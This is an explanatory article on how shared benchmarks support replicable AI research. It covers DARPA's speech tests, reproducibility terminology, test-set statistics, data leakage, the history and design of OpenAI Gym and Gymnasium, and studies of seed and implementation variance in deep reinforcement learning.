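# Shared challenge problems and benchmarks as a route to replicable AI research

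## What is a shared challenge problem, and how is it meant to make results replicable?

A shared challenge problem, usually called a benchmark, is a published task with fixed rules and a metric, on which different research groups test their methods. AI researchers have benchmarks for recognising images, transcribing speech, answering exam questions and playing video games. Without common rules, results are hard to compare. If two groups test their methods for reading handwriting on different collections of letters, the better score may only mean that the letters were neater. Testing both methods on the same letters removes that doubt. Advocates of shared problems also expect that a group that reads about a result will be able to reproduce it.

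### The parts of a challenge problem

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark for prediction tasks: a statement of what the model must predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Its example is MNIST, a benchmark from the 1990s in which the model must name the handwritten digit in a small grey image. The metric is accuracy, the share of images the model names correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard the problem as solved.

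In reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, a simulated task, or "environment", takes the place of the dataset. OpenAI Gym is the best-known software collection of these environments. Designers often also supply example solutions, which are working code for at least one method. They give each release of the benchmark a version number, and some publish variants, which are deliberately altered forms of the problem.

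Each part removes an accidental reason for two groups to get different numbers. An early case shows this well because the organisers were still finding out what they had to standardise. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* documents the June 1988 round of speech recognition tests that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held for the laboratories it funded. Every system transcribed 300 recorded sentences by 12 speakers twice, once with a grammar that limited which word could follow which and once without it. The organisers allowed no other change between the two runs.

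Eight of the 12 test speakers also appeared in recordings that the laboratories used for development, so DARPA's researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers that excluded all 12. If each laboratory had picked its own training recordings, nobody could have told whether a better result came from the method or the recordings.

Scoring was also a problem. Carnegie Mellon University's system wrote "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus", and the system from the company BBN wrote San Diego as two words where the reference transcript had one. A simple comparison would have marked both as errors, so the National Bureau of Standards fixed a spelling convention and gave every laboratory the same scoring program. A common program makes scores comparable, but any flaw in it affects everyone's scores. A researcher named Hunt simulated a very poor system that left out 26.9% of the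 words, and the figure came out as 0.16% under this scoring method. The bias was slight for good systems, and the share of words correct was nearly right even for the poor one.

A newcomer group that runs the supplied example solutions and gets the published scores knows that it has installed everything properly, and can then trust the score of its own method. The example solutions also give everyone a common point of comparison.

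Readers can tell from a version number that a test has changed, as it did in the October 1987 round. For each of four speakers, the organisers reused ten sentences that BBN's system had done poorly on in March, hoping to show progress on hard material. This lowered the average score, so the October and March figures did not measure the same thing, and Pallett recommended reporting the hard sentences separately. The 1987 rounds also included something like a variant of the test, in which people spoke into a microphone on the spot. The systems did about as well on these speakers as on the recorded ones.

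### Four ways of getting a result again

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines *repeatability* as researchers being able to reliably repeat their own computation. *Reproducibility* means that an independent group gets the same result using the authors' own artifacts (their code, data and other digital material). *Replicability* means that an independent group gets the same result using artifacts it developed entirely by itself. Replication is also commonly used more broadly to include getting the same finding on newly collected data.

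ACM used to define "replicated" and "reproduced" the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced that the two terms would be swapped to match their use in other sciences. A paper with a "replicated" badge from 2019 therefore has what ACM now calls a reproduced result. To deal with the confusion, ACM put a version number on each badge.

*Generalisability*, which is not on ACM's list, means that a finding also holds on problems other than the one it came from.

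Suppose a classifier uses chest X-rays from one hospital to decide whether each patient has pneumonia, and its developers report 90% accuracy on images they had set aside. They run the program again with the same seed, the number that fixes its random choices, and get 90% again, so the result is repeatable. A second group gets 90% with the same code and images, so the result is also reproducible. But suppose some patients had several X-rays, and the developers let these fall into both the training and test sets. The classifier could then recognise patients instead of disease, and the second group would reproduce the mistake by using the same split. A third group writes its own program from the published description, splits the images by patient, and gets 82%, so the result fails to replicate.

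Suppose instead that the developers had split the images properly and the third group had also got 90%. The classifier could still fail at another hospital. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study in which models trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's images did not work on another's, because hospitals produce X-rays in subtly different ways. How to describe this failure depends on what the developers claimed. If they claimed that the classifier detects pneumonia in X-rays generally, they tested it on the wrong images. If they claimed this only for their own hospital, the finding stands but does not generalise.

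Machine learning papers do not use these words consistently. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) sorted 101 papers published since 2017 and found that they used the same few labels for eight different concerns. The largest group, about 20%, dealt with deciding which of several models is better. Reproducibility in ACM's sense accounted for about 17% and replicability for about 16%. Only 4% were about whether a method's original code gives similar results on different data. Kapoor and Narayanan use a stricter definition, calling a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available *and* the analysis is correct. Under this definition, a bug counts as a failure even if rerunning the code gives the same result.

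*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off. The more a research group shares, the more likely another group is to get the same numbers, including any errors. A group that has only the written description is less likely to match the numbers, but if it reaches the same conclusion with new code and other data, it has stronger evidence that the conclusion holds widely. A challenge problem involves a lot of sharing, which makes reproduction easy. It also helps a group that writes its own implementation, since the data and scoring stay the same. But it cannot show that a finding holds on fresh test data unless somebody collects them.

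### Training data, test data and sampling error

The split between training and test data guards against overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur elsewhere. A program that simply stored every MNIST training image with its label would score 100% on those images but could not classify new ones, so the score that matters comes from images the model has not seen. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the split a promise that the learning algorithm will use only the training data to fit the model. On most public benchmarks, little enforces this promise, since anyone can download the test set.

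What the test score estimates has an exact definition. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for the correct answer, and ℓ for the penalty on one item, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish the *empirical error*, the average penalty over the n items in the test set,

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

from the *expected error*, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty over the whole population from which the items came. A researcher observes the empirical error and wants to know the expected one. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the step. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. The items must be independent draws from one and the same distribution. And there must be enough of them.

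Researchers can relax each condition, but doing so has a drawback. If developers keep adjusting a model to its score on the same test set, for example, the score may rise without any real improvement, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. According to textbook statistics, machine learning should have had this problem long ago, because, as Hardt writes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, statisticians taught that a test set belongs in a vault, and machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet.

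The third condition comes down to arithmetic. Suppose that a model gets 90% of 10,000 test items right. Each item is either right or wrong, so for a true accuracy p the variance per item is p(1 − p), here 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error of the average, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is the square root of that variance divided by the number of items:

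√(0.09 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

If a model scores 90% on 10,000 test items, its real accuracy is probably between 89.4% and 90.6%, because measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. With only 100 items it would be 3 points, and a score of 90% would hardly distinguish a model from one that scores 86%.

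Sharing the test set makes it easier to distinguish a real difference between models from chance. Suppose a rival model scores 90.5%, half a point above the first. If each model had been tested on its own 10,000 items, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.42 points, and the gap could easily be chance. On the same 10,000 items, much of the chance variation cancels out because an unusually hard item is hard for both. If exactly one model is right on 400 of the items, the rival on 225 and the first model on 175, the standard error of the gap is only 0.2 points. The half-point lead then looks fairly solid, at least for these two trained models. The calculation leaves out the variation from training the same method again with another seed, which produces a somewhat different model.

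Researchers often don't report how uncertain their results are. Kapoor and Narayanan found that nine of 12 papers on predicting civil war included no significance test or measure of uncertainty. One paper tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war and reported a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that score. The model's lead over its rivals could easily have been due to chance.

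### From DARPA's speech tests to the common task method

The idea is older than DARPA's tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace many of its principles to Bill Highleyman, who set them out in a 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters and posted his dataset to other researchers. Few researchers adopted his approach, and for the next quarter of a century American AI researchers relied largely on grants with few conditions. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of the field that draws on interviews and archives, DARPA's managers often could not judge the work they funded, so they went by the speaker's confidence and the other grant holders' expressions.

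Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and the field lost its funding for most of the next 15 years. When DARPA returned to it in the mid-1980s, the agency wanted proof of progress. Koch and Peterson credit a programme manager, Allen Sears, with proposing that researchers compete for the highest accuracy on recordings they had not seen. The winner would get the grant, and everyone would have to disclose their methods. Mark Liberman, a University of Pennsylvania linguist who wrote the best-known account of the episode, instead credits Sears's colleague Charles Wayne, who organised the first competition in 1987. Liberman says the aim was to protect funders from glamour and deceit. Several teams would work in parallel on one well-defined task with shared data,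 and an objective score would show which had made the most progress. Liberman calls this the common task method, and others call it the common task framework.

The first competition set a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon against a statistical one from BBN, of a kind that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". Koch and Peterson report that the statistical system won narrowly in 1987 and decisively a year later, when five more teams competed. The narrow win is somewhat doubtful because the two systems took different tests. By Pallett's account, BBN tested its system in March 1987 on 100 recorded sentences by four speakers whose voices it had been trained on, while Carnegie Mellon used a different 100 sentences by ten speakers whose voices its system had not been trained on. The organisers first used a single set of recordings for both kinds of system in June 1988, the round with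 the decisive win, so that people could compare them on identical material.

The method spread from speech to translation, document search and computer vision, first with DARPA funding and later without it. Koch and Peterson write that, over time, getting the best score on a known benchmark became necessary, though never sufficient, for publication at the leading machine learning conferences.

### Donoho's three ingredients

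In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho argues that rapid progress in machine learning comes from combining three practices: researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on challenge problems with a public score. Where all three are routine and take almost no effort, the field has what Donoho calls frictionless reproducibility. A researcher can then rerun another team's experiment, or a modified version of it, within minutes of hearing about it.

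Donoho supports this by considering what happens when each ingredient is missing. A field with shared data and code but no challenge can check its analyses, but has no agreed task to focus attention and no score to improve. With data and a challenge but no shared code, as in the million-dollar Netflix contest of 2009, the winner is known but other researchers cannot build on the winning method. Donoho adds that random tweaks can win a close contest, so without the code nobody finds out whether the method was any good. Clinical researchers often share tasks and algorithms while patient data stay private, so there is no common dataset to test on. In Donoho's account, the scored challenge gives researchers a reason to reproduce other people's work, and the shared data and code make it possible.

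The argument explains well why results are easy to reproduce in such a field. Its larger claim, that this ease is why machine learning has advanced so fast, rests on Donoho's reading of the history of several fields, which also differed in funding and computing power. Obstacles to reproduction remain. Semmelrock and colleagues report that only about a third of researchers share their data and fewer share their source code. One review found that only 16 of 257 machine learning papers on medical images shared their data or used public datasets. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists 16 replies that the journal printed alongside Donoho's article, including Lorena Barba's "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction".

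### What happens without a common task

Some of the best evidence for challenge problems comes from fields that adopted machine learning without them. A political scientist or doctor who uses a model to support a scientific claim typically has the whole dataset from the start, splits it into training and test sets alone, and chooses the metric. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 published reviews of errors in such work, covering 17 fields. Every review had found data leakage, which affected 294 papers in total. Leakage means that the data contain a link between the inputs and the answer that will be absent when the model is put to use, and it nearly always inflates the score. Their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, hosted by Princeton University, had grown to 648 papers from 30 fields by May 2024. These totals are a minimum, and they give no error rate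 for science as a whole because Kapoor and Narayanan started from reviews that had found errors.

They sort leakage into eight types in three families. In the first, the training and test data are not kept separate, because there is no test set, the researcher fills in missing values or selects variables using both sets together, or the same record appears in both. In the second, the model uses information it should not have, as when a study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. In the third, the test set does not match the claim, because it contains data older than the training data when the claim is a forecast, includes other records from patients in the training data, or is an unrepresentative sample.

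In civil war prediction, several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the 12 papers with complete code and data and found errors in four, which were exactly the four that claimed the large advantage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did no better in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Other researchers could rerun the code of all four papers, so making it available had not been enough to prevent the errors.

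Kapoor and Narayanan recommend the common task framework wherever a field can adopt it. The framework combines agreed training data and metrics, a secret test set, a public leaderboard, and an impartial third party that prepares the data and does the scoring. This would prevent most mixing of training and test data, because competitors would not have the test set. The test set could still fail to match the claim, since the organisers can choose badly too. Seven of the 22 reviews found problems even in work on standard datasets, often because nobody had fixed the metric or the split between training and test data.

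### The charge of narrowing

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend the framework but warn that communities that adopt it tend to pursue one accuracy figure and neglect other things they should want from a model. Koch and Peterson make this problem the centre of their history. They argue that DARPA's tests replaced the many standards by which scientists usually judge work, such as explanation, simplicity and economy, with predictive accuracy alone. This settled disputes that argument had not, and for some twenty years it coexisted with great variety in the field. Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced those plots. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks and improves reliably with more data and computing power, suits such tables well, and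 Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture".

Koch and Peterson argue that if researchers can publish in the best places only by beating the highest score, it is safest for them to improve a method that already scores well. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) makes the same point and lists approaches that faded after about 2014, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks. *Position* (2026) cites Koch and Peterson in arguing that the field should value ideas over small leaderboard gains.

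It is harder to say how much of the narrowing is due to benchmarks. Koch and Peterson themselves attribute deep learning's victory to large datasets, faster computers and technology companies' money. Donoho points out that scored challenges had improved face, fingerprint and voice recognition for decades using quite different methods. In Donoho's account, deep learning took over after AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Donoho credits the contest and not the winner, arguing that other designs could have delivered the same jump and that investment might have followed one of those if someone had entered it. This also means that a single entry in the 2012 contest may have decided which method the field went on to study.

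## How did OpenAI Gym put the idea into software?

The ImageNet contest could use a stored collection of photographs, but reinforcement learning needs a running program, called the environment, because the agent's actions affect what happens next. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the picture on a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment then sends back a new observation and a numerical reward. A run from a starting position to an end, such as one game, is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return. The agent looks by trial and error for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the average return.

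When OpenAI released Gym in 2016, it said two things were slowing down reinforcement learning research. The first was a shortage of good benchmarks. The closest equivalent to ImageNet would be a large and varied collection of environments, but the free collections had too little variety and were often hard to install. The second was that papers used slightly different versions of the same task, and a small change to the reward or the available actions can make a task much easier or harder.

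Gym put many environments into one free package. The first release had small textbook problems, arithmetic tasks such as adding long numbers, Atari video games, the board game Go against a fixed computer opponent, and simulated robots.

### Reset and step

CartPole, one of the textbook problems, simulates a pole hinged to a cart on a frictionless track. The agent must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The task's documentation page, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, lists four numbers in each observation: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. (The Farama Foundation is the non-profit organisation that now maintains the software.)

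The agent's program needs only two commands. The command `reset` starts an episode by setting all four numbers to random values between −0.05 and 0.05, and returns them. The command `step` takes an action, 0 for left or 1 for right, and moves the simulation forward by a fiftieth of a second. In the current software it returns five things:

- the new observation
- the reward, which is +1 for every step
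- a flag called "terminated", which is true if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre
- a flag called "truncated", which is true if the episode has reached its limit of 500 steps
- extra information for debugging

The table shows the start of an invented episode. The numbers follow from the physical constants in *fehu*, an OCaml package that reimplements the task.

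| Step | Push | Cart position | Cart velocity | Pole angle (radians) | Pole angular velocity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reset | – | 0.010 | −0.020 | 0.030 | 0.010 | – |
| 1 | right | 0.010 | 0.175 | 0.030 | −0.273 | +1 |
| 2 | right | 0.013 | 0.369 | 0.025 | −0.556 | +1 |
| 3 | left | 0.020 | 0.174 | 0.014 | −0.256 | +1 |

The pole starts out leaning 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) to the right. Two pushes to the right drive the cart under it, and the pole begins to swing back to the left. The agent then pushes left to slow the swing. Suppose it eventually reacts too late and the pole passes 12 degrees on step 43. Every step earns +1, including that one, so the return is 43. An agent that never drops the pole gets 500. Because the starting values are random, a single episode is weak evidence of an agent's skill, so researchers average over many.

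CartPole also shows how easily two groups can end up with different tasks. OpenAI's *Leaderboard*, a wiki page on which Gym users listed their scores, gives the limit as 15 degrees instead of 12. A version programmed from that description would be easier. The current software also has an option for an older reward rule, which gives −1 for the step on which the pole falls and 0 for every other step. Under that rule, the return of the 43-step episode is −1. Groups that run the same code with the same settings avoid both discrepancies, even if the description is wrong.

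### What the designers chose to fix

Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) explain in *OpenAI Gym* why the software standardises environments but not agents. Some agents learn after every step and others learn from many steps at once, so a standard form for agents would have hindered one kind or the other. Any program that can call `reset` and `step` can therefore use Gym. But this standardises only part of an experiment, since two groups can both use CartPole, give their agents the same name, and still have written quite different learning programs.

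The designers also wanted researchers to report both how fast an agent learns and how well it performs in the end. Final performance is the average return after training. Learning time, or *sample complexity*, can be the number of episodes an agent needs before its average return passes a threshold. If one agent reaches the threshold on CartPole after 150 episodes and another after 1,500, but both end up with perfect scores, a table of final scores would show a tie. Brockman and colleagues wanted both figures because a group can raise final performance by spending more on computing, so comparing final scores alone may show only who had more computers. Reporting learning time was an attempt to keep the habit of plotting performance against the amount of training data, which Koch and Peterson say supervised learning was losing.

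This measure is rough, however. Brockman and colleagues admit that the threshold is ad hoc. It might, for example, be set at 90% of what a very heavily trained agent can achieve. Episodes also vary in length. A CartPole episode may last 20 steps or 500, so two agents with the same number of episodes may have had very different amounts of practice.

To keep results comparable over time, the designers promised to raise an environment's version number whenever its behaviour changed. CartPole-v0 stops after 200 steps and CartPole-v1 after 500, so a perfect return of 200 on v0 would be mediocre on v1. The changelog in *jesryu/gym*, a user's copy of OpenAI's Gym code, records several such changes. In 2019 the Taxi task, in which the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, went from v2 to v3 because its map lacked a wall that was in the original paper. The Atari games moved to v4 in 2017. A seed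 still determined the course of a run, but it produced a different run than before because the games' emulator had a new random number generator.

A version number identifies how a task behaves, but someone still has to notice when that behaviour is wrong. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* report that Taxi moved to v4 in April 2026 because its rainy-weather option had not worked as documented.

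At first, Gym also logged runs by default. Its Monitor component recorded every step and reset, occasionally saved videos, and collected enough data to draw a learning curve, which shows how the return changes during training. Users could post all this to Gym's website. According to the changelog, the Monitor began recording seeds in May 2016 and stopped in November. In December, OpenAI turned the Monitor into an add-on that users had to switch on themselves.

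### Peer review in place of a hidden test set

Gym had no hidden test set. An agent trained on CartPole, for example, is normally scored on CartPole too, with only the starting values differing from one episode to the next. A researcher can try hundreds of settings, keep the one that happens to suit that task, and report a high score for a method that is no better in general. Brockman and colleagues recognized this danger and gave parameter tuning as an example. They considered running each user's code on environments the user had never seen, but thought this would take too much computing.

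Gym relied on readers to check results. Its website asked everyone who submitted a result for a write-up that described the algorithm, listed its parameters and linked to the code, so that others could reproduce the result and judge whether the method had overfitted. The site took some inspiration from Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning contests with leaderboards, but its designers wanted people to share ideas more than to compete. In the launch announcement, OpenAI said it had decided against "traditional leaderboards" because people can overfit or hand-craft a solution to a particular task, and it cared about how general a technique is. OpenAI planned to start by selecting interesting contributions itself and hoped the community would take over that job.

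Reading code is a good way to catch a hand-made solution but much less useful for detecting tuning. A setting of 0.0007 looks the same in the code whether the researcher chose it in advance or after 200 trials on the same task. To tell the difference, a reviewer would need a record of the discarded trials, and OpenAI did not ask for one.

### What became of the results website

*Integrating with OpenAI Gym*, a guide for users of the reinforcement learning package rllab, told them to submit a result by registering for an account and uploading the recorded run once their program had finished. The site accepted results only from supported environments. On its wiki, OpenAI explained how to make an easier version of the Mountain Car task, with 250 steps instead of 200, but added that users could not upload results from it.

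The scoreboard site lasted less than two years. In January 2018 OpenAI deleted the scoreboard code from Gym, noting in the changelog that the site no longer existed. A wiki page replaced it. The reasoning was that a simpler page might do the job more efficiently. Anyone can edit the wiki page, and users began copying the old scores to it.

The wiki is the best surviving evidence of whether peer review took hold, and it suggests that people shared a lot of code but rarely recorded any checking. Many entries link to a write-up, but on Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-jointed arm, fewer than half of the 19 do. Of the three entries with the best scores, two have no link and the third is marked as taken down.

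The entries are also hard to compare. On one version of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing task, the number of episodes before an agent solved the problem ranges from 16 to 499,474, and users did the counting themselves. The top score for a walking robot comes from a run limited to 2,000 steps instead of the standard 1,000, which gave it more time to collect reward. The top entry for Mountain Car is listed as needing "0" episodes because its creator had worked out a formula for driving the car, so the agent learned nothing. The creator disclosed this in the entry, but it is still first in a table meant for learning algorithms.

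The review process worked as the designers intended for one entry. A user reported an average of 901 on Car Racing, just above the 900 needed to solve it. Other users downloaded the trained agent and got 820. They found that its creator had added extra reward during training, which is a legitimate technique, but had also left it in the final score. They could find the error only because the code was public. The 901 remains in the table with a note beneath it. The page records no other such check, though people may have rerun other entries without saying so.

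Later researchers have tried to provide the records without the review. Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open RL Benchmark* that the raw data behind learning curves are rarely available, so researchers usually have to repeat old experiments from scratch. Their public collection holds about 25,000 runs, which took 72,000 hours in total. Each run comes with its settings, seed, the exact versions of the software it depended on and the command that started it.

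In a demonstration, they took the code behind existing runs of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, changed one calculation, and ran the new version in 15 environments. It did worse than the original on Atari games and about as well on the other tasks. Anyone can check a comparison like this against the original runs. Gym's website was meant to allow such checks too, but with data that users chose to upload.

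### Gymnasium and the two ways to end an episode

OpenAI put few resources into Gym after the release. According to the Farama Foundation (2022), nobody was maintaining it by late 2020, and in early 2021 OpenAI handed control to the volunteers who later set up the foundation. By then, attempts to install Gym often failed. In October 2022 the foundation released Gymnasium, a copy of Gym that it would maintain from then on.

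An old image dataset still opens on a new computer, but an environment is software and stops working as the software around it changes. A notice on Gym's old documentation site says that the package does not support version 2 of NumPy, a basic Python library for numerical work. The usual open-source remedy is for someone to repair their own copy, but the Farama Foundation argues that this suits benchmarks badly because everyone needs to run the same version. It therefore wanted one neutral organisation to look after the code. Gymnasium, its successor to Gym, is now the standard, and the foundation counts more than 400 million installations across all its libraries. Even so, old versions get harder to run. In June 2025 the foundation moved versions 2 and 3 of the simulated robots to a separate package because they depended on software that nobody maintained.

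The most important change to the interface concerns how episodes end. In the original Gym, `step` returned a single flag, "done", which was true both when the pole fell and when time ran out. Many learning algorithms need to know which of these happened, because they estimate the *value* of each situation, meaning the future reward that the agent can expect from it. They do this by moving the estimate towards a target. With r for the reward, V(s′) for the estimated value of the next situation, and γ for a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less, the usual target is r + γ · V(s′). If the pole has fallen, there is no future reward and the target is just r. If the clock has stopped the episode while the pole was upright, the agent could have gone on collecting reward, so the second term should stay. Many programs used

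target = r + γ · (1 − done) · V(s′),

which removes the future reward in both cases. The right formula is

target = r + γ · (1 − terminated) · V(s′).

In CartPole the difference is large. With γ = 0.99, a pole that never falls has a value of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. When the pole is well balanced at step 200, both formulas give a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If it is just as well balanced at step 500, the old formula gives 1, as though the pole had just fallen. The observation doesn't include the step number, so the old formula trains the agent toward both 100 and 1 for the same four numbers.

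*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a car race over a fixed number of laps to show how the distinction between termination and truncation affects behaviour. If the finish is a termination, nothing after the line counts, so the best agent may cross it at a speed that would cause a crash immediately afterwards. If the finish is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued.

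The old software recorded the reason for an ending in its extra information, but the documentation did not explain this, and most users missed it. In July 2022 the maintainers looked at the top four Google results for tutorials on DQN, a well-known algorithm that learns values in this way. Only one handled the two endings correctly, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. Four tutorials are a small sample and weak evidence about research code, but students learn from such pages. Two groups could have run the same algorithm on the same version of an environment and got different results because one of them had copied the mistake.

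Since late 2022, `step` has returned two flags to supply the missing information, and old code fails with an error until its owner updates it. The maintainers rejected a backward-compatible change because old programs would have kept ignoring the information, and nobody would have been prompted to fix them. The correction makes scores harder to compare over time, because it changes how agents learn and the name CartPole-v1 does not show whether a published score came before or after it.

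The maintainers also changed how users set the seed. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* explains that some environments, especially emulated games, can fix their random choices only at the start of an episode. Users could call the old seeding command at any time, which gave inconsistent results, so they now pass the seed to `reset`.

### The same interface for language models

An interface that makes no assumptions about the agent can also serve a language model. BrowserGym provides one for web agents, which are language models that operate a web browser for a user. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a situation much like the one OpenAI found in 2016. Researchers had produced many benchmarks for web agents, each with its own code, and anyone testing an agent on several of them had to adapt it to each.

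BrowserGym lets agents run these benchmarks through Gymnasium's `reset` and `step` methods. The observation contains the user's instructions, a list of open tabs, a structured description of the current page and a screenshot. Every element on the page has a number. An action is a short command, such as a click on element 169, or a piece of Python code. If an action fails, for instance because a menu covers the button, the next observation includes the error message so the agent can try something else.

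To show what this allows, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues tested six models, all now superseded, on six benchmarks. On one set of office software tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 39.1% of the time, and GPT-4o came second with 8.5%.

Two of Gym's design decisions work less well for web agents. BrowserGym, like Gym, leaves the agent to its developer, who also decides how much of the page the model sees and in what form. A score therefore measures the model together with the code around it. Version numbers also do less to keep results comparable, because some web benchmarks use live websites, which their owners can change at any time. Sample complexity no longer applies when the model is already trained.

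Agentick, a 2026 leaderboard, compares agents trained by reinforcement learning with language models and with models that also process images, all on the same tasks. It uses 25 official seeds for each task at each level of difficulty, so every agent faces the same starting conditions. Returns on different tasks have different scales, so Agentick converts them:

score = (agent's return − random agent's return) / (oracle's return − random agent's return).

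The oracle is a reference solution. If random actions earn 20, the oracle earns 500 and an agent earns 260, the agent scores 240/480, or 0.5. Developers run the evaluation themselves, check the files with a supplied program and email them in. They therefore have the official seeds during development and can tune their agents to them, much as Gym's users could tune to CartPole.

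## Do two groups get the same result on the same reinforcement learning benchmark?

Gym fixed the task but left the learning program, its settings and the number of runs to each research group. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured how much those choices can change a score. They tested TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR, four popular algorithms with public code for deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network. Most of their experiments used two of Gym's simulated robots: Hopper-v1, a single leg that falls over easily, and HalfCheetah-v1, a more stable two-legged runner. They generally changed one thing at a time and ran each set-up five times with different seeds.

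### Changing only the seed

A seed sets the network's starting values and the random actions that the agent tries. Small differences can grow, because an agent that happens to find a good way of running early then learns from better data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote" and lists other sources of variation, including the order in which the agent revisits stored experience and graphics chips that do not repeat a calculation exactly.

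Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings but different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, as though two laboratories had done the same experiment. The two learning curves were clearly apart. A t-test, a standard check on whether chance could explain a gap between two averages, gave p = 0.0016. Taken at face value, this means chance would produce such a gap less than twice in a thousand tries, so the test indicated a real difference between two groups that had run the same algorithm.

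The p-value is probably too small, because the test covered the whole course of training and the points along one run's curve depend on each other. HalfCheetah was also the task on which seeds mattered most. But researchers were drawing conclusions from samples of this size. Of seven well-known papers that Henderson and colleagues checked, five reported between three and nine runs, and the other two reported only their best few runs.

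With so few runs, even a large lead may be due to chance. On Walker2d, another of Gym's robots, ACKTR's average return was 44% higher than DDPG's, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%.

### Changing the code and the settings

Two groups that say they used TRPO may have used different programs. The table gives the average return over five runs for three public implementations, all using a policy network with two layers of 64 units.

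| TRPO implementation | Hopper-v1 | HalfCheetah-v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

OpenAI's version of TRPO did best on Hopper and by far the worst on HalfCheetah. The comparison was imperfect because Henderson and colleagues used larger batches of experience for the original code and rllab, and rllab estimated values with a simple linear formula instead of a neural network. But papers often leave out such details, and a reader who saw only the name TRPO would not know about them.

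Some of these details may matter more than a paper's idea. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) cites a study by Engstrom and colleagues, who concluded that small improvements in PPO's code explain most of the difference in performance between PPO and TRPO, an earlier algorithm. A group that programmed both algorithms from their equations alone might therefore fail to replicate that difference. *What Matters* itself reports more than 250,000 experiments on such choices in five simulated robot tasks. Performance depended surprisingly heavily on the agent's initial distribution of actions.

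Network size also affected the results. On HalfCheetah, PPO averaged 2,201 with two layers of 64 units and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. On Hopper, its average fell from 2,790 to 61 with the larger network. The original TRPO code did about as well with either network. By a standard measure, each PPO update changed the policy about 34 times as much with the larger network, so PPO's other settings probably needed adjusting as well.

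Henderson and colleagues also tested reward scaling, in which researchers multiply every reward by a constant, often 0.1, to make learning more stable. Scaling does not change which policy is best, but on HalfCheetah, DDPG could fail to learn when the constant was below 0.01. The effect of scaling differed from task to task.

These experiments probably exaggerate how much two careful groups' results would differ, since a careful group would retune the other settings after changing the network. But researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives an example from Atari. A method called SimPLe was reported to beat Rainbow, an established algorithm, but another group tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger.

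### Conclusions from a handful of runs

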